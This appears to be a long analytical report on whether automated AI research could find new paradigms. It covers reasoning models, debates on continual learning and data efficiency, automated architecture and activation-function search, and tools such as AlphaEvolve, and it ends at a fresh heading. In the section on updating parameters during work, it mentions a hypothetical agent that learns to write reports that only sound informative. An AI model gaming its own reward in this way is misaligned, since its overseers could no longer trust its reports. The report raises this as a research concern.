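Reasoning models clearly gave developers a new input to scale, the compute a model uses while answering. Ordinary models gained little from more of it. When researchers had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. R1 writes fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and gets much better results from the extra compute. Chain-of-thought prompting had already let models make some use of this input in 2022, but reinforcement learning made it worth scaling. If Ord is right that most of the gains come from longer reasoning, that strengthens the case that reasoning models provided a new input to scale.

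The other test, whether the innovation changed what further scaling achieves, gives a less certain result. Ho and Berg's factor of ten is not evidence either way, because they did not measure whether the gain grows with the size of the base model. DeepSeek's results suggest that it does, since the method failed on its first small models and worked on larger ones. Khatri and colleagues also measured higher ceilings for larger models, which supports the same conclusion. If the gain does grow with model size, a bigger pretraining run now achieves more than it did before reinforcement learning was added to training. This is probable but not proven, because the models in these comparisons also differed in their training data.

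By this report's definition, reasoning models were a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues would probably disagree, because they count reinforcement learning after pretraining as part of the current paradigm.

### Could an automated system have found them?

The transformer beat its rivals in a small experiment as soon as somebody thought of it. The idea behind reasoning models, by contrast, was available for years but failed in small experiments. A system without original ideas could make the second kind of discovery much more easily, because it could keep a list of published methods that had worked poorly and try them again whenever a larger base model became available.

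The cost would not have been prohibitive. The main run for R1-Zero would have cost about $202,000 to rent, so 100 runs of that size, one for each shelved idea, would cost about $20 million. Khatri and colleagues' curves could reduce the cost further, since they predict a run's final result from its early part. The system would also be good at finding simplifications like DeepSeek's, which skipped the usual training on human demonstrations and dropped step-by-step checking, because an automated search can easily try removing a component.

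A single run for each idea would not be enough, though. PPO would have looked poor with its default setting, and so might a run that capped the length of solutions too early. The system would have to try several configurations of an idea that had already failed, which would multiply the compute needed and require a reason to keep going. DeepSeek's researchers moved to larger models after their early failures. Their own results argued against this, but it was a fairly ordinary choice in a field where many methods improve with scale.

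In 2023, STaR and policy gradients were harder to pick out of the literature than they are now. Tree search and step-by-step checking looked at least as promising, and an automated research system would have had thousands of other published ideas to retest. With enough compute, it could have tried all the main candidates, so it probably would have found reasoning models, though perhaps later than people did. It would have missed them if it had dropped every idea after one failed trial.

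## Continual learning and other capabilities said to be missing

Some researchers think current methods lack abilities that scaling has not produced so far, in which case retrying old ideas at a larger scale may not be enough. They most often name continual learning (lasting improvement from experience during use) and data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example). Human researchers rely on both. A new hire at an AI company is usually far more useful after a year than in the first week, partly from having watched a few dozen experiments succeed or fail.

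### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to do jobs for the podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, and they did not improve with practice, while his human editors did because they noticed for themselves what worked with the audience.

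Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, each student instead gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks users are in the teacher's position when they rewrite a prompt.

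In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he estimated that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Like Millidge, he also cited what AI companies buy as evidence, arguing that training a model to use Excel would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. He accepted that teaching common tools once is more efficient than having every copy learn them, but argued that most jobs also need skills that nobody can teach in advance. For example, a biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to do that for her laboratory's slides, but it would need another training pipeline for her next small task.

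The macrophage example is strong, but the argument from spending is weaker, because a company that expects automated researchers in three years needs something to sell until then, and businesses will pay for a model that is good at Excel.

### Sutskever, LeCun and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a broader claim in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. He did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He thought models lacked reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what they had learned to new situations.

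Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

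Sutskever later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. His claim is therefore compatible with steadily rising benchmark scores, which makes it harder to refute. *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026), an opinion piece in the newsletter TheSequence, objects that the leading models of 2026 still contain a transformer, and that their gains come from better data, reinforcement learning, memory and tools. This description is fair, but Sutskever had predicted gains of that kind. His clearest public statements date from 2025, so they are little evidence of whether the advances of 2026 changed his mind.

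Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent years leading AI research at Meta, goes further. He thinks predicting text cannot give a system a good model of the physical world, and he wants systems that learn to predict events by observing them. Sutskever credits him with pointing out that teenagers learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. LeCun still rejected language models as a path to human-level intelligence in September 2026. But much of his objection is about the physical world, and AI research takes place in code, so even if he is right about robots, automated research could continue without them.

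Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, gave the most quoted estimate. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on about 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out, not on a calculation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that Karpathy had a demanding idea of an agent, something like an employee or intern one could hire.

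Karpathy soon changed his view of what agents could do. In October he said that they "just don't work". By December he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand to leaving about 80 per cent to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In October 2026 he wrote that advanced agents could do in weeks what had taken some of the most experienced professionals years, and that a few people were watching "the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a ten-year wait for useful agents, but they don't show when he now expects a system that learns like an employee.

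Patel changed his mind too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that he expected superintelligence by 2030. His two main reasons were AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer and METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. But 11 days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. So he still thinks the gap exists, but no longer expects it to hold up AI research for long.

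His reversal is not independent evidence, because he was reacting to the same METR report as many other people. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi thought people were right to shorten their forecasts but that some were shortening them too much, too fast.

### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters, so training it on one thing can damage what it has learned about another. A simple example is a network with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results.

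Suppose the network has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It is then trained to give 3 for (1, 0). Training changes only w₁, because w₂ has no effect when the second input is zero, and it stops when w₁ reaches 3. The network now gives 4 for (1, 1). The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would give the right answer for both, and training would have found them if it had continued to use the old example alongside the new one.

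Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as equally unavoidable in today's language models. Developers limit it by mixing many kinds of data during training and by freezing the parameters before release. A model's parameters therefore don't change when a user tells it that it did a good job.

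A model can still learn within a conversation, because it takes account of all the text in its context window, the text it can process at once. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. After about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions, because his versions were now in its context. It lost what it had learned when the session ended.

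Coding tools try to save such lessons by summarising a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Anthropic's Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken him and the model a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Notes also can't make a model more capable. A note can record that a run crashed at a certain learning rate, but a model that is poor at spotting the early signs of an unstable run will still be poor at it after reading the note.

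This gap may be smaller for AI research than for most work. Patel's worry about summaries doesn't extend to software engineering, because so much of it is already text, and experiment logs and training scripts are text too. The hardest lessons to write down are probably about which ideas are worth trying.

### Learning from few examples

Data efficiency is a separate problem. A system could remember everything it ever learned and still need 10,000 examples to learn each thing.

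People need far less data than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 160 million by age 15. A model pretrained on ten trillion tokens has processed roughly 50,000 times as much text. Sutskever says the 15-year-old knows much less than the model but knows it more deeply, and does not make the mistakes that models make.

One explanation for how quickly people learn is that evolution prepared them for some tasks. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, and says it might explain how quickly teenagers learn to drive. He thinks it doesn't explain mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and concludes that people may have a better learning method. But evolution could also have produced general abilities that help with mathematics, such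 as planning and handling symbols, so his argument doesn't rule out a large inherited advantage. Sutskever also raises the possibility that neurons do more computation than researchers think, which would make matching people harder.

In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt put the computation of a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, more than 3,000 times as much. If AI learned as much per example as the best people do, with a similar amount of computation, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He infers that AI will fall short of human data efficiency for some time, or that matching it will take much more compute per example.

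Poor data efficiency is especially costly in research, because each example can be an experiment. Suppose an agent needs feedback on 10,000 experiments to learn which kinds of idea tend to work, and each takes 1,000 GPU-hours. At the two dollars an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, the experiments would cost $20 million. An experienced person might learn the same thing from a few dozen. Feedback also comes late, because in the simplest form of reinforcement learning a model learns nothing until it has finished the whole task. Sutskever thinks a better value function, an estimate of how well things are going, would let a model learn as soon as a line of work looked unpromising. He says this would only speed up learning that is already possible, and so would not close the gap in generalisation.

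### Four ways round the problem

The simplest workaround is to give a model longer context and files for notes, which requires no change to its parameters. Agents already work this way, but the evidence for it is mixed. Agents now finish long projects, yet *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) measures how coding agents degrade over long tasks that come in repeated rounds.

Another approach is to retrain the model often on what its copies have done. In a reply to Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, described a company adding a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work. He called the early version inelegant and expected better methods to replace it. Frequent retraining avoids forgetting only if the company keeps mixing in old material, which costs money. If it uses nine old examples for every new one,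 each update takes ten times as much compute as training on the new data alone.

Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, and that companies had not offered this as an easy-to-use feature because they had more valuable things to fix first. If so, the lack of on-the-job learning in today's products is weak evidence that it is hard to build.

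A more ambitious approach is to update the model's parameters while it works. Greenblatt suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which he compares to a step of reinforcement learning. An AI could do the same, using colleagues' comments and its own assessment of the results. He thinks current models are worse at this for two reasons. They learn less from each update, and their judgement of their own work becomes unreliable once training optimises against it. For example, an agent that rewarded itself for informative experiments might learn to write reports that only sounded informative. He regards these as differences of degree and says AI is improving at both.

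Richard Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed are more confident. On Sequoia Capital's podcast they called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, which keeps a network able to learn by continually resetting a few little-used units. But keeping the ability to learn doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, and a cure that works in small networks might not work in a large language model.

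The last approach copies the brain's division of labour. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. In the two-parameter example, this would mean keeping the new fact in a separate store and gradually moving it into w₁ and w₂ along with the old fact. *Nested Learning* by Behrouz and colleagues (2025) explores a related idea, updating different parts of a model at different speeds.

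Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel's comments in late November 2026 suggest that nobody had done so by then. But Patel has always expected gradual progress. He compares continual learning to learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving.

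### Can agents discover what they lack?

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (30 December 2025), Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of deep learning, because the field had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He made an exception for continual learning and data efficiency. He found it plausible that AI lagged humans in both, and would not have been surprised if developers had closed only a small part of the gap.

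But he doubted that AI research needs either ability to speed up dramatically. He thought systems like today's, trained on far more varied and much longer tasks, might automate all or almost all of it. Pooling lessons from every deployed copy could make up for learning little from each one. Large file systems, regular parameter updates and quickly built training environments could stand in for continual learning. Once automation had accelerated research, he expected the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon. He still held this view in November 2026, saying in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that data inefficiency and similar limits would "melt away relatively quickly".

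Patel had criticized this argument a few weeks before Kokotajlo published it. He compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He wrote that people have looked for a general learning algorithm for most of a century, and that he found it very implausible that automated researchers would find one without a child's basic learning abilities.

A researcher can work out how to build an ability they lack. The people who made AlphaGo, for example, could not play Go as well as it did. Some research into continual learning can be done without that ability. A researcher can train a small network on one task and then another, and measure how well it still does the first. This test is quick and gives a numerical score, so agents could try thousands of methods, including the many that people proposed and abandoned over the past 35 years. Reasoning models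 were developed from a similar collection of old ideas.

Other parts look harder. People have had the same simple test for decades without solving the problem, and a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. Testing whether an agent has become a better colleague after six months of work also takes six months. A company could run a thousand such trials at once, but it could only shorten them by simulating the workplace at high speed.

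Kokotajlo's workarounds also work least well for the most unusual research. Pooling the experience of all copies works well when many of them face the same kind of problem, as they do in ordinary programming. But a leading company does only a few of its largest training runs a year, so the copies would have little experience of them to pool. A training environment also needs a clear measure of success, and a new research direction may not have one until long after researchers have chosen it.

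How soon the missing shifts would follow depends on which parts of the work agents speed up. Suppose people would need eight more years to reach human-level continual learning. If agents make only half of that work almost instantaneous, the wait falls to about four years. If they also do the other half five times as fast, it falls to about ten months. Kokotajlo's "soon after" therefore depends on agents helping a great deal with choosing and interpreting experiments as well as running them. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated him in November, doubted that better AI could keep speeding up research for long if compute and real-world data stayed fixed.

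I think the first half of Kokotajlo's argument is stronger than the second. AI research can probably speed up a lot without continual learning, and seems to have done so already at Anthropic. It is much less certain that faster research would soon supply the missing abilities, because the remaining work would be what current agents do worst. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people's data efficiency. This supports Kokotajlo's order of events, but it rests on a similar judgement about how far the workarounds can go.

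### Long tasks without continual learning

Agents can now do a lot without continual learning. In February 2026, as The Decoder reported, Karpathy described an agent that took 30 minutes to build a video-analysis dashboard, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. By October he was writing about thousands of agents working together on projects so large that people struggled to review the results. His example was the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI had released, which he thought mathematicians might be studying for some time.

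These results are impressive, but mathematics is a favourable case, partly because an agent can often start the next problem without having learned anything from the last. In six months of research on a new kind of model, the early results should change how the researcher thinks about the later ones.

Experienced users mainly report weaknesses other than poor memory. Karpathy complained in January that models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and wrote 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that weak judgement and poor self-checking limit what people gain from models in research and engineering. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive.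 In the same conversation, Beren Millidge named poor generalisation together with unsolved continual learning as the most likely technical reason for superintelligence not to arrive by 2036. He thought this outcome unlikely, partly because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.

These explanations are hard to separate because people acquire much of their judgement by learning on the job. To help separate them, a company could set agents to work on a research project lasting several months and replace half of them midway with fresh copies that receive all the notes. If the fresh copies did as well as the agents that stayed, the notes would have captured everything the agents had learned. But this wouldn't show that continual learning is unnecessary, because the fresh copies would also do as well if the agents had learned nothing useful. The company would also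 need to have people work on a similar project, to see whether they kept getting more productive while the agents did not.

Kokotajlo hoped for better data on how an AI's performance rises with the time it spends on a task, and said it could change his mind a lot in either direction. If agents levelled off after a few days while people kept improving for months, and neither longer context nor more frequent retraining closed the gap, the lack of continual learning would be a real obstacle to automated research. If agents found a method that let a large model keep learning without forgetting, with people contributing little beyond the compute and the goal, Patel's original objection would be wrong.

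## Neural network components found by automated search

Researchers automated parts of AI research long before language models could write code. Starting in 2016, several Google teams ran programs that searched for better network designs, activation functions and training rules by trying many candidates. The programs had no understanding of the problem, so their results are fairly direct evidence of how far brute force can replace insight.

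Most of these searches follow the same steps:

1. People define a search space, the set of candidates that the program may try.
2. The program picks a candidate and trains a small network with it on a proxy task, a cheap substitute for the task people care about.
3. The program scores the result and uses the score to pick better candidates.
4. After many rounds, people check whether the winner also works in larger networks and on other tasks.

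The best idea may lie outside the search space, the proxy task may rank candidates wrongly, or each trial may take so much compute that the program can try only a few.

### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small network called a controller to design other networks. The controller generated each design as a series of choices, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer of an image classifier. A program then built and trained the network and measured its accuracy on new images. That accuracy was the controller's reward under Williams's 1992 policy-gradient method, so the controller became more likely to repeat choices that had led to high accuracy.

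Zoph and Le's search trained 800 candidates at a time on 800 GPUs and tested 12,800 designs in total. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the run took two weeks, or about 11,000 GPU-days. The best design misclassified 3.65 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar human design. But its error rate was 4.47 per cent before they widened every layer by hand, and the best human design had an error rate of 3.46 per cent with about two-thirds as many parameters.

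They also searched for a replacement for the LSTM's cell, the formula that updates its running summary. The space held about 6 × 10^16 formulas, and the controller tried about 15,000. On a small collection of news text, the winner reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.)

This lead did not last. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists an LSTM with better protection against memorising its training text at 57.3. Another LSTM, with an output layer redesigned by people, reached 54.4, better than any search-found cell in the comparison.

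The search space was a more serious problem because every formula in it took the previous summary as an input. The transformer, which other Google researchers published the following year, keeps no such summary, so this search could not have found it with any amount of compute.

### How well random search does

Zoph and Le found their controller clearly better than random choice. Li and Talwalkar repeated the comparison in a later search space, which other researchers had designed for a method called DARTS. They picked cells at random, trained each one briefly and continued with only the best quarter at each stage. In two GPU-days they tried more than 300 cells, and the best scored 56.4, compared with 55.7 for DARTS with about the same compute. A second random method, in which all candidates shared one set of parameters, scored 55.5, though a repeat with different random seeds scored 56.5.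 In image classification, DARTS kept a small lead, with an average error of 2.76 per cent against 2.85.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) explain in *AutoML-Zero* that random search can do so well because researchers build search spaces to be dense with good solutions, which makes the choice of search method matter less. Much of the credit then belongs to whoever designed the space. That weakens Clark's example of neural architecture search, because people decided what could vary and the program only chose the values.

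Li and Talwalkar also found that short training runs can mislead a search. They ran DARTS four times and trained the four winning image classifiers for longer. The design that led after 100 passes through the data was the worst of the four after 600 passes, and the one that finished best had been third after 100.

### Swish and the gate around it

The most successful product of these early searches is an activation function. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) searched for a replacement for ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their program built formulas by applying two simple functions, such as a square or a sine, to a unit's input and combining the results, for example by multiplication. It tried every formula in small versions of this space and used a controller to choose which to try in the large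 ones (around 10^12 possibilities). It tested each formula by training a small image classifier with it for 10,000 steps.

Complicated formulas consistently did worse than simple ones. The researchers chose this formula and named it Swish:

f(x) = x × σ(βx)

Here σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a constant or a trainable number. As with ReLU, large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero, but the transition is smooth. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that a year of work on one family of architectures had added 1.3 points. Six of the eight best formulas also worked in larger networks, so this proxy task was reasonably good.

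The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, but Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed the version with β = 1 for reinforcement learning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, also tested that version and found it worse than their own GELU but usually better than ReLU. They derived GELU by reasoning about networks that randomly drop some of their inputs, and one of their approximations to it is Swish with β = 1.702, so the search and their probabilistic argument led to almost the same curve.

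Swish is now common in language models because Noam Shazeer put it inside a gate in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In his SwiGLU, the network computes two signals from the same input, applies Swish to one and multiplies the result by the other. Human researchers invented gates, which go back to the LSTM, and in 2016 Yann Dauphin and colleagues published the simple form that Shazeer adapted. The search that found Swish could not have found SwiGLU, because its formulas could combine a unit's input only with itself.

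SwiGLU's gate contributed more to its improvement over ReLU than the Swish function did. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with many different activation functions. The loss at the end of pretraining was 1.838 with ReLU, 1.847 with Swish alone (slightly worse), and 1.789 with SwiGLU. A gate with no activation function reached 1.798, so the gate accounted for about four-fifths of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU (or three-fifths, by the loss early in training). A gate with GELU reached 1.792, almost as good as SwiGLU.

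Shazeer found SwiGLU by trying several functions in the gate and keeping what worked, not through theory. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), he attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence", and the reasons for it are still poorly understood. An automated search could have done the same if its search space had included gates.

### Few changes to the transformer carried over

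Like ideas found by search, some ideas from human researchers work in one setting and fail in others. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. Fedus and colleagues reimplemented dozens of these changes in one codebase and tested each on several language tasks. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant.

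Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard transformer, seven of them by less than 0.02. The other eight all came from two human ideas, with five using gated activation functions and three using mixture-of-experts or similar designs.

One of the 51 was the Evolved Transformer, which a Google team had found by evolutionary search starting from the original transformer. Its final loss was 1.863, worse than the standard transformer's 1.838. It did better on one set of language-understanding tasks but much worse on summarisation. It had been an improvement in the setting where the search found it, and most of the human proposals in the study had also been improvements in their original settings.

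Fedus and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new implementation was correct. Because the fixed settings may still have put some variants at a disadvantage, the researchers tried 25 configurations of one weak variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the standard transformer. The researchers suggest that a change's success often depends on details of the code around it.

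A gain in one codebase is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, whether a person or a program proposed the change. Testing each promising change in several codebases would help, and programs could do this more persistently than people, but it would multiply the cost of testing.

### Learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

AutoML-Zero went further than other searches in trying to remove human judgement from the search space. Real and colleagues represented a learning algorithm as a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, roughly those that people learn by the end of high school. The list left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

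The search kept a population of programs, all empty at first. In each cycle it took ten at random, copied the best, changed the copy slightly and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change might insert or remove an instruction, or alter what an instruction worked on. Good programs are rare in such a space, as few as one in 10^12 even for a trivial task, so random search was ineffective. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and a run used between 100 and 1,000 processes for five days. At the top of these ranges, a run would test about 4 × 10^12 programs.

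Evolutionary search produced a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent, the standard training method. In further runs on simple image tasks, it also found the techniques of multiplying signals together, normalising gradients and averaging a network's weights over time. When training data was scarce, it found a technique similar to dropout, which randomly disables units to prevent memorisation. Researchers had taken decades to develop these methods.

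However, all of these methods were already known. The search could run so many trials only because each one took less than a millisecond on average. Its tasks were to tell two kinds of tiny image apart, after a projection had reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. Any algorithm whose advantage appears only after hours of training would have looked useless on these proxy tasks, so they had replaced the search space as the limit.

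### Primer, Lion and a learned reinforcement-learning rule

Later searches started from the best human designs and used more realistic tests. For *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues at Google used a program that repeatedly modified the code of a transformer language model. Two simple changes produced most of the gain: squaring the output of ReLU, and adding a small convolution inside each attention layer so that a token's signals mix with those of its neighbours. At 500 million parameters, the resulting model needed about a quarter of the training compute of a standard design of the time.

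So's team also reported that Primer's advantage grew with compute, which would make it a rare case of a search finding a scale-dependent innovation. Developers would have had a strong reason to adopt Primer if this had held in the largest models. Some later models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, use squared ReLU, but Primer's convolution never became standard, possibly because newer baselines had already gained much of the same benefit in other ways. Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapping gains of this kind.

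Xiangning Chen and colleagues searched for a better optimiser (training rule) than AdamW in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their program started from AdamW and tested variations on small tasks. The researchers retested the best candidates on progressively larger tasks to check that the results held, then simplified the winner by hand and called it Lion. Lion changes every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses a running average of past gradients only to decide the direction. It needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

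Chen's team reported that Lion reduced the compute for pretraining one image model up to fivefold, but in language models it performed only about as well as AdamW or slightly better. AdamW remained the usual choice, though some developers replaced it with Muon, which Keller Jordan and others designed by hand in 2024. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a version of Muon to train its Kimi K2 model in 2025.

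The result that looks least like a rediscovery is a reinforcement-learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. Such a rule tells an agent how to change its behaviour after seeing what happened. Their rule was a neural network, and many agents learned to play games with it while a second learning process adjusted it so that agents using it would score higher. The rule beat the leading human-designed methods on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did very well on sets of games not used to discover it.

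People normally decide what a reinforcement-learning agent should predict, such as its future score. Oh's team left some of the predictions undefined, and the automated search determined how the learning rule used them. The result is closer to a new concept than a new activation function would be. But the researchers still supplied the framework, and every environment came with a score. They did not test the rule on language models, so it is unclear whether it would help train them.

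### Language models that propose the changes

Random changes to a program usually break it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is an evolutionary search that uses language models to write the changes instead, so most of them make some sense. A user provides a working program and a way of scoring it. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt and asks a Gemini model for an improvement, then runs the new version, scores it and stores it for later rounds.

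AlphaEvolve produced several improvements in Google's own AI infrastructure:

- It sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which reduced Gemini's total training time by one per cent.
- It sped up a GPU implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 per cent.
- It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

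The system also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 recursive method. So it can find results that are not in its training data, at least where a computer can check the answer exactly.

A gain of one per cent is small compared with a year's progress in AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer would need about 110 such gains to match it. The improvements also do the same mathematics faster, like about a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and do not change what a model can learn from more compute. They are still useful, because finding them took days where skilled engineers would have needed weeks.

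ShinkaEvolve (2025), a similar system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, found a new formula for balancing the work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. This is closer to model design, but it improves one term of an existing method. AlphaEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's results fit the pattern that Cunningham and colleagues thought plausible, in which research agents are better at raising scores than at making breakthroughs, although both systems ran on 2025 models.

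### What a modern open model contains

The table lists the main architectural parts of Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, a convenient example because its design is public. Newer models may differ in details.

| Part | What it does | First published | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Lets each token draw on earlier tokens | 2017, as the basis of the transformer | People |
| Residual connections | Add each block's input to its output | 2015 | People |
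| RMS normalisation | Rescales the signals inside the network | 2019 | People |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 2021 | People |
| Gated feed-forward layer | Multiplies two signals computed from the same input | 2016 | People |
| Swish curve in the gate | Shapes one of the two signals | 2016–2017 | People, then search |
| Mixture-of-experts (larger versions only) | Sends each token through part of the network | 2017, in its modern form | People |

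*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) confirms that the smaller Qwen3 models use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma uses GELU in its gate instead of Swish, the activation function found by automated search.

Automated search contributed one item on this list, a curve that people had found first and that works about as well as the human-designed alternative. Search did not produce attention, mixture-of-experts or the idea of pretraining on text. But far more people have worked on these designs by hand than have run searches, so the list is weak evidence of how much each approach achieves for the same effort. The list also leaves out the settings, data filters and low-level code that developers tune partly by automated trial and error, which make a model better or cheaper without adding new parts.

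### Space, proxy task or cost?

Different factors limited different searches. Zoph and Le's search space excluded the transformer, and the search space used to find Swish excluded the gate. AutoML-Zero's search space was wide enough, but its proxy tasks were too small to reveal much. For searches over full-sized language models, the main difficulty is cost. Testing 12,800 designs, as Zoph and Le did, at 1,000 GPU-hours each and $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $26 million, and each training run would still be far smaller than those of the leading models.

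These limits also depend on each other. Ramachandran and colleagues describe the central trade-off between a narrow search space, which contains nothing new, and a wide one, which is too hard to search. Language models ease this trade-off because they are trained on a large amount of working code, so they can propose changes anywhere in a program without first trying trillions of useless ones. A system like AlphaEvolve can therefore search a space almost as wide as AutoML-Zero's with thousands of trials or fewer.

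Real and colleagues warned that human-designed building blocks bias a search towards human-designed algorithms, and a language model's judgments of what looks reasonable probably bias it towards ideas that people have already published. A language model trained only on text from before 2017 and asked to improve the LSTM would have seen attention in its training data, because researchers were already adding it to recurrent networks for translation. It might have proposed removing the recurrence, or it might have only tried to design better recurrent cells, as most people in the field did.

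Fewer trials also make each search cheaper, but a full-sized training run costs the same however the candidate was found. If a language model needed 500 candidates where the old search needed 12,800, the $26 million cost would fall to $1 million. A developer could use the savings to test each candidate at a larger scale, which would help with the proxy problem.

Language models otherwise do little to reduce the search's reliance on small proxy tasks. AlphaEvolve's clearest successes came where it hardly needed a proxy, since timing a kernel takes seconds and the result holds in the real training run. The quality of a new architecture is much harder to measure in a small test, particularly if its advantage grows with scale. A model that could predict large-scale results from small experiments would do more to overcome this limit than one that only proposed better candidates.

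## What AI research agents have found so far

Research agents do more of the job themselves than the search programs in the previous section. A research agent is a language model with tools for writing code, searching the web and launching training runs, and it can work for days with little help. Agents have so far done best on tasks where a program can score the result and worst on tasks where only an expert can judge it.

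### Post-training a small model in ten hours

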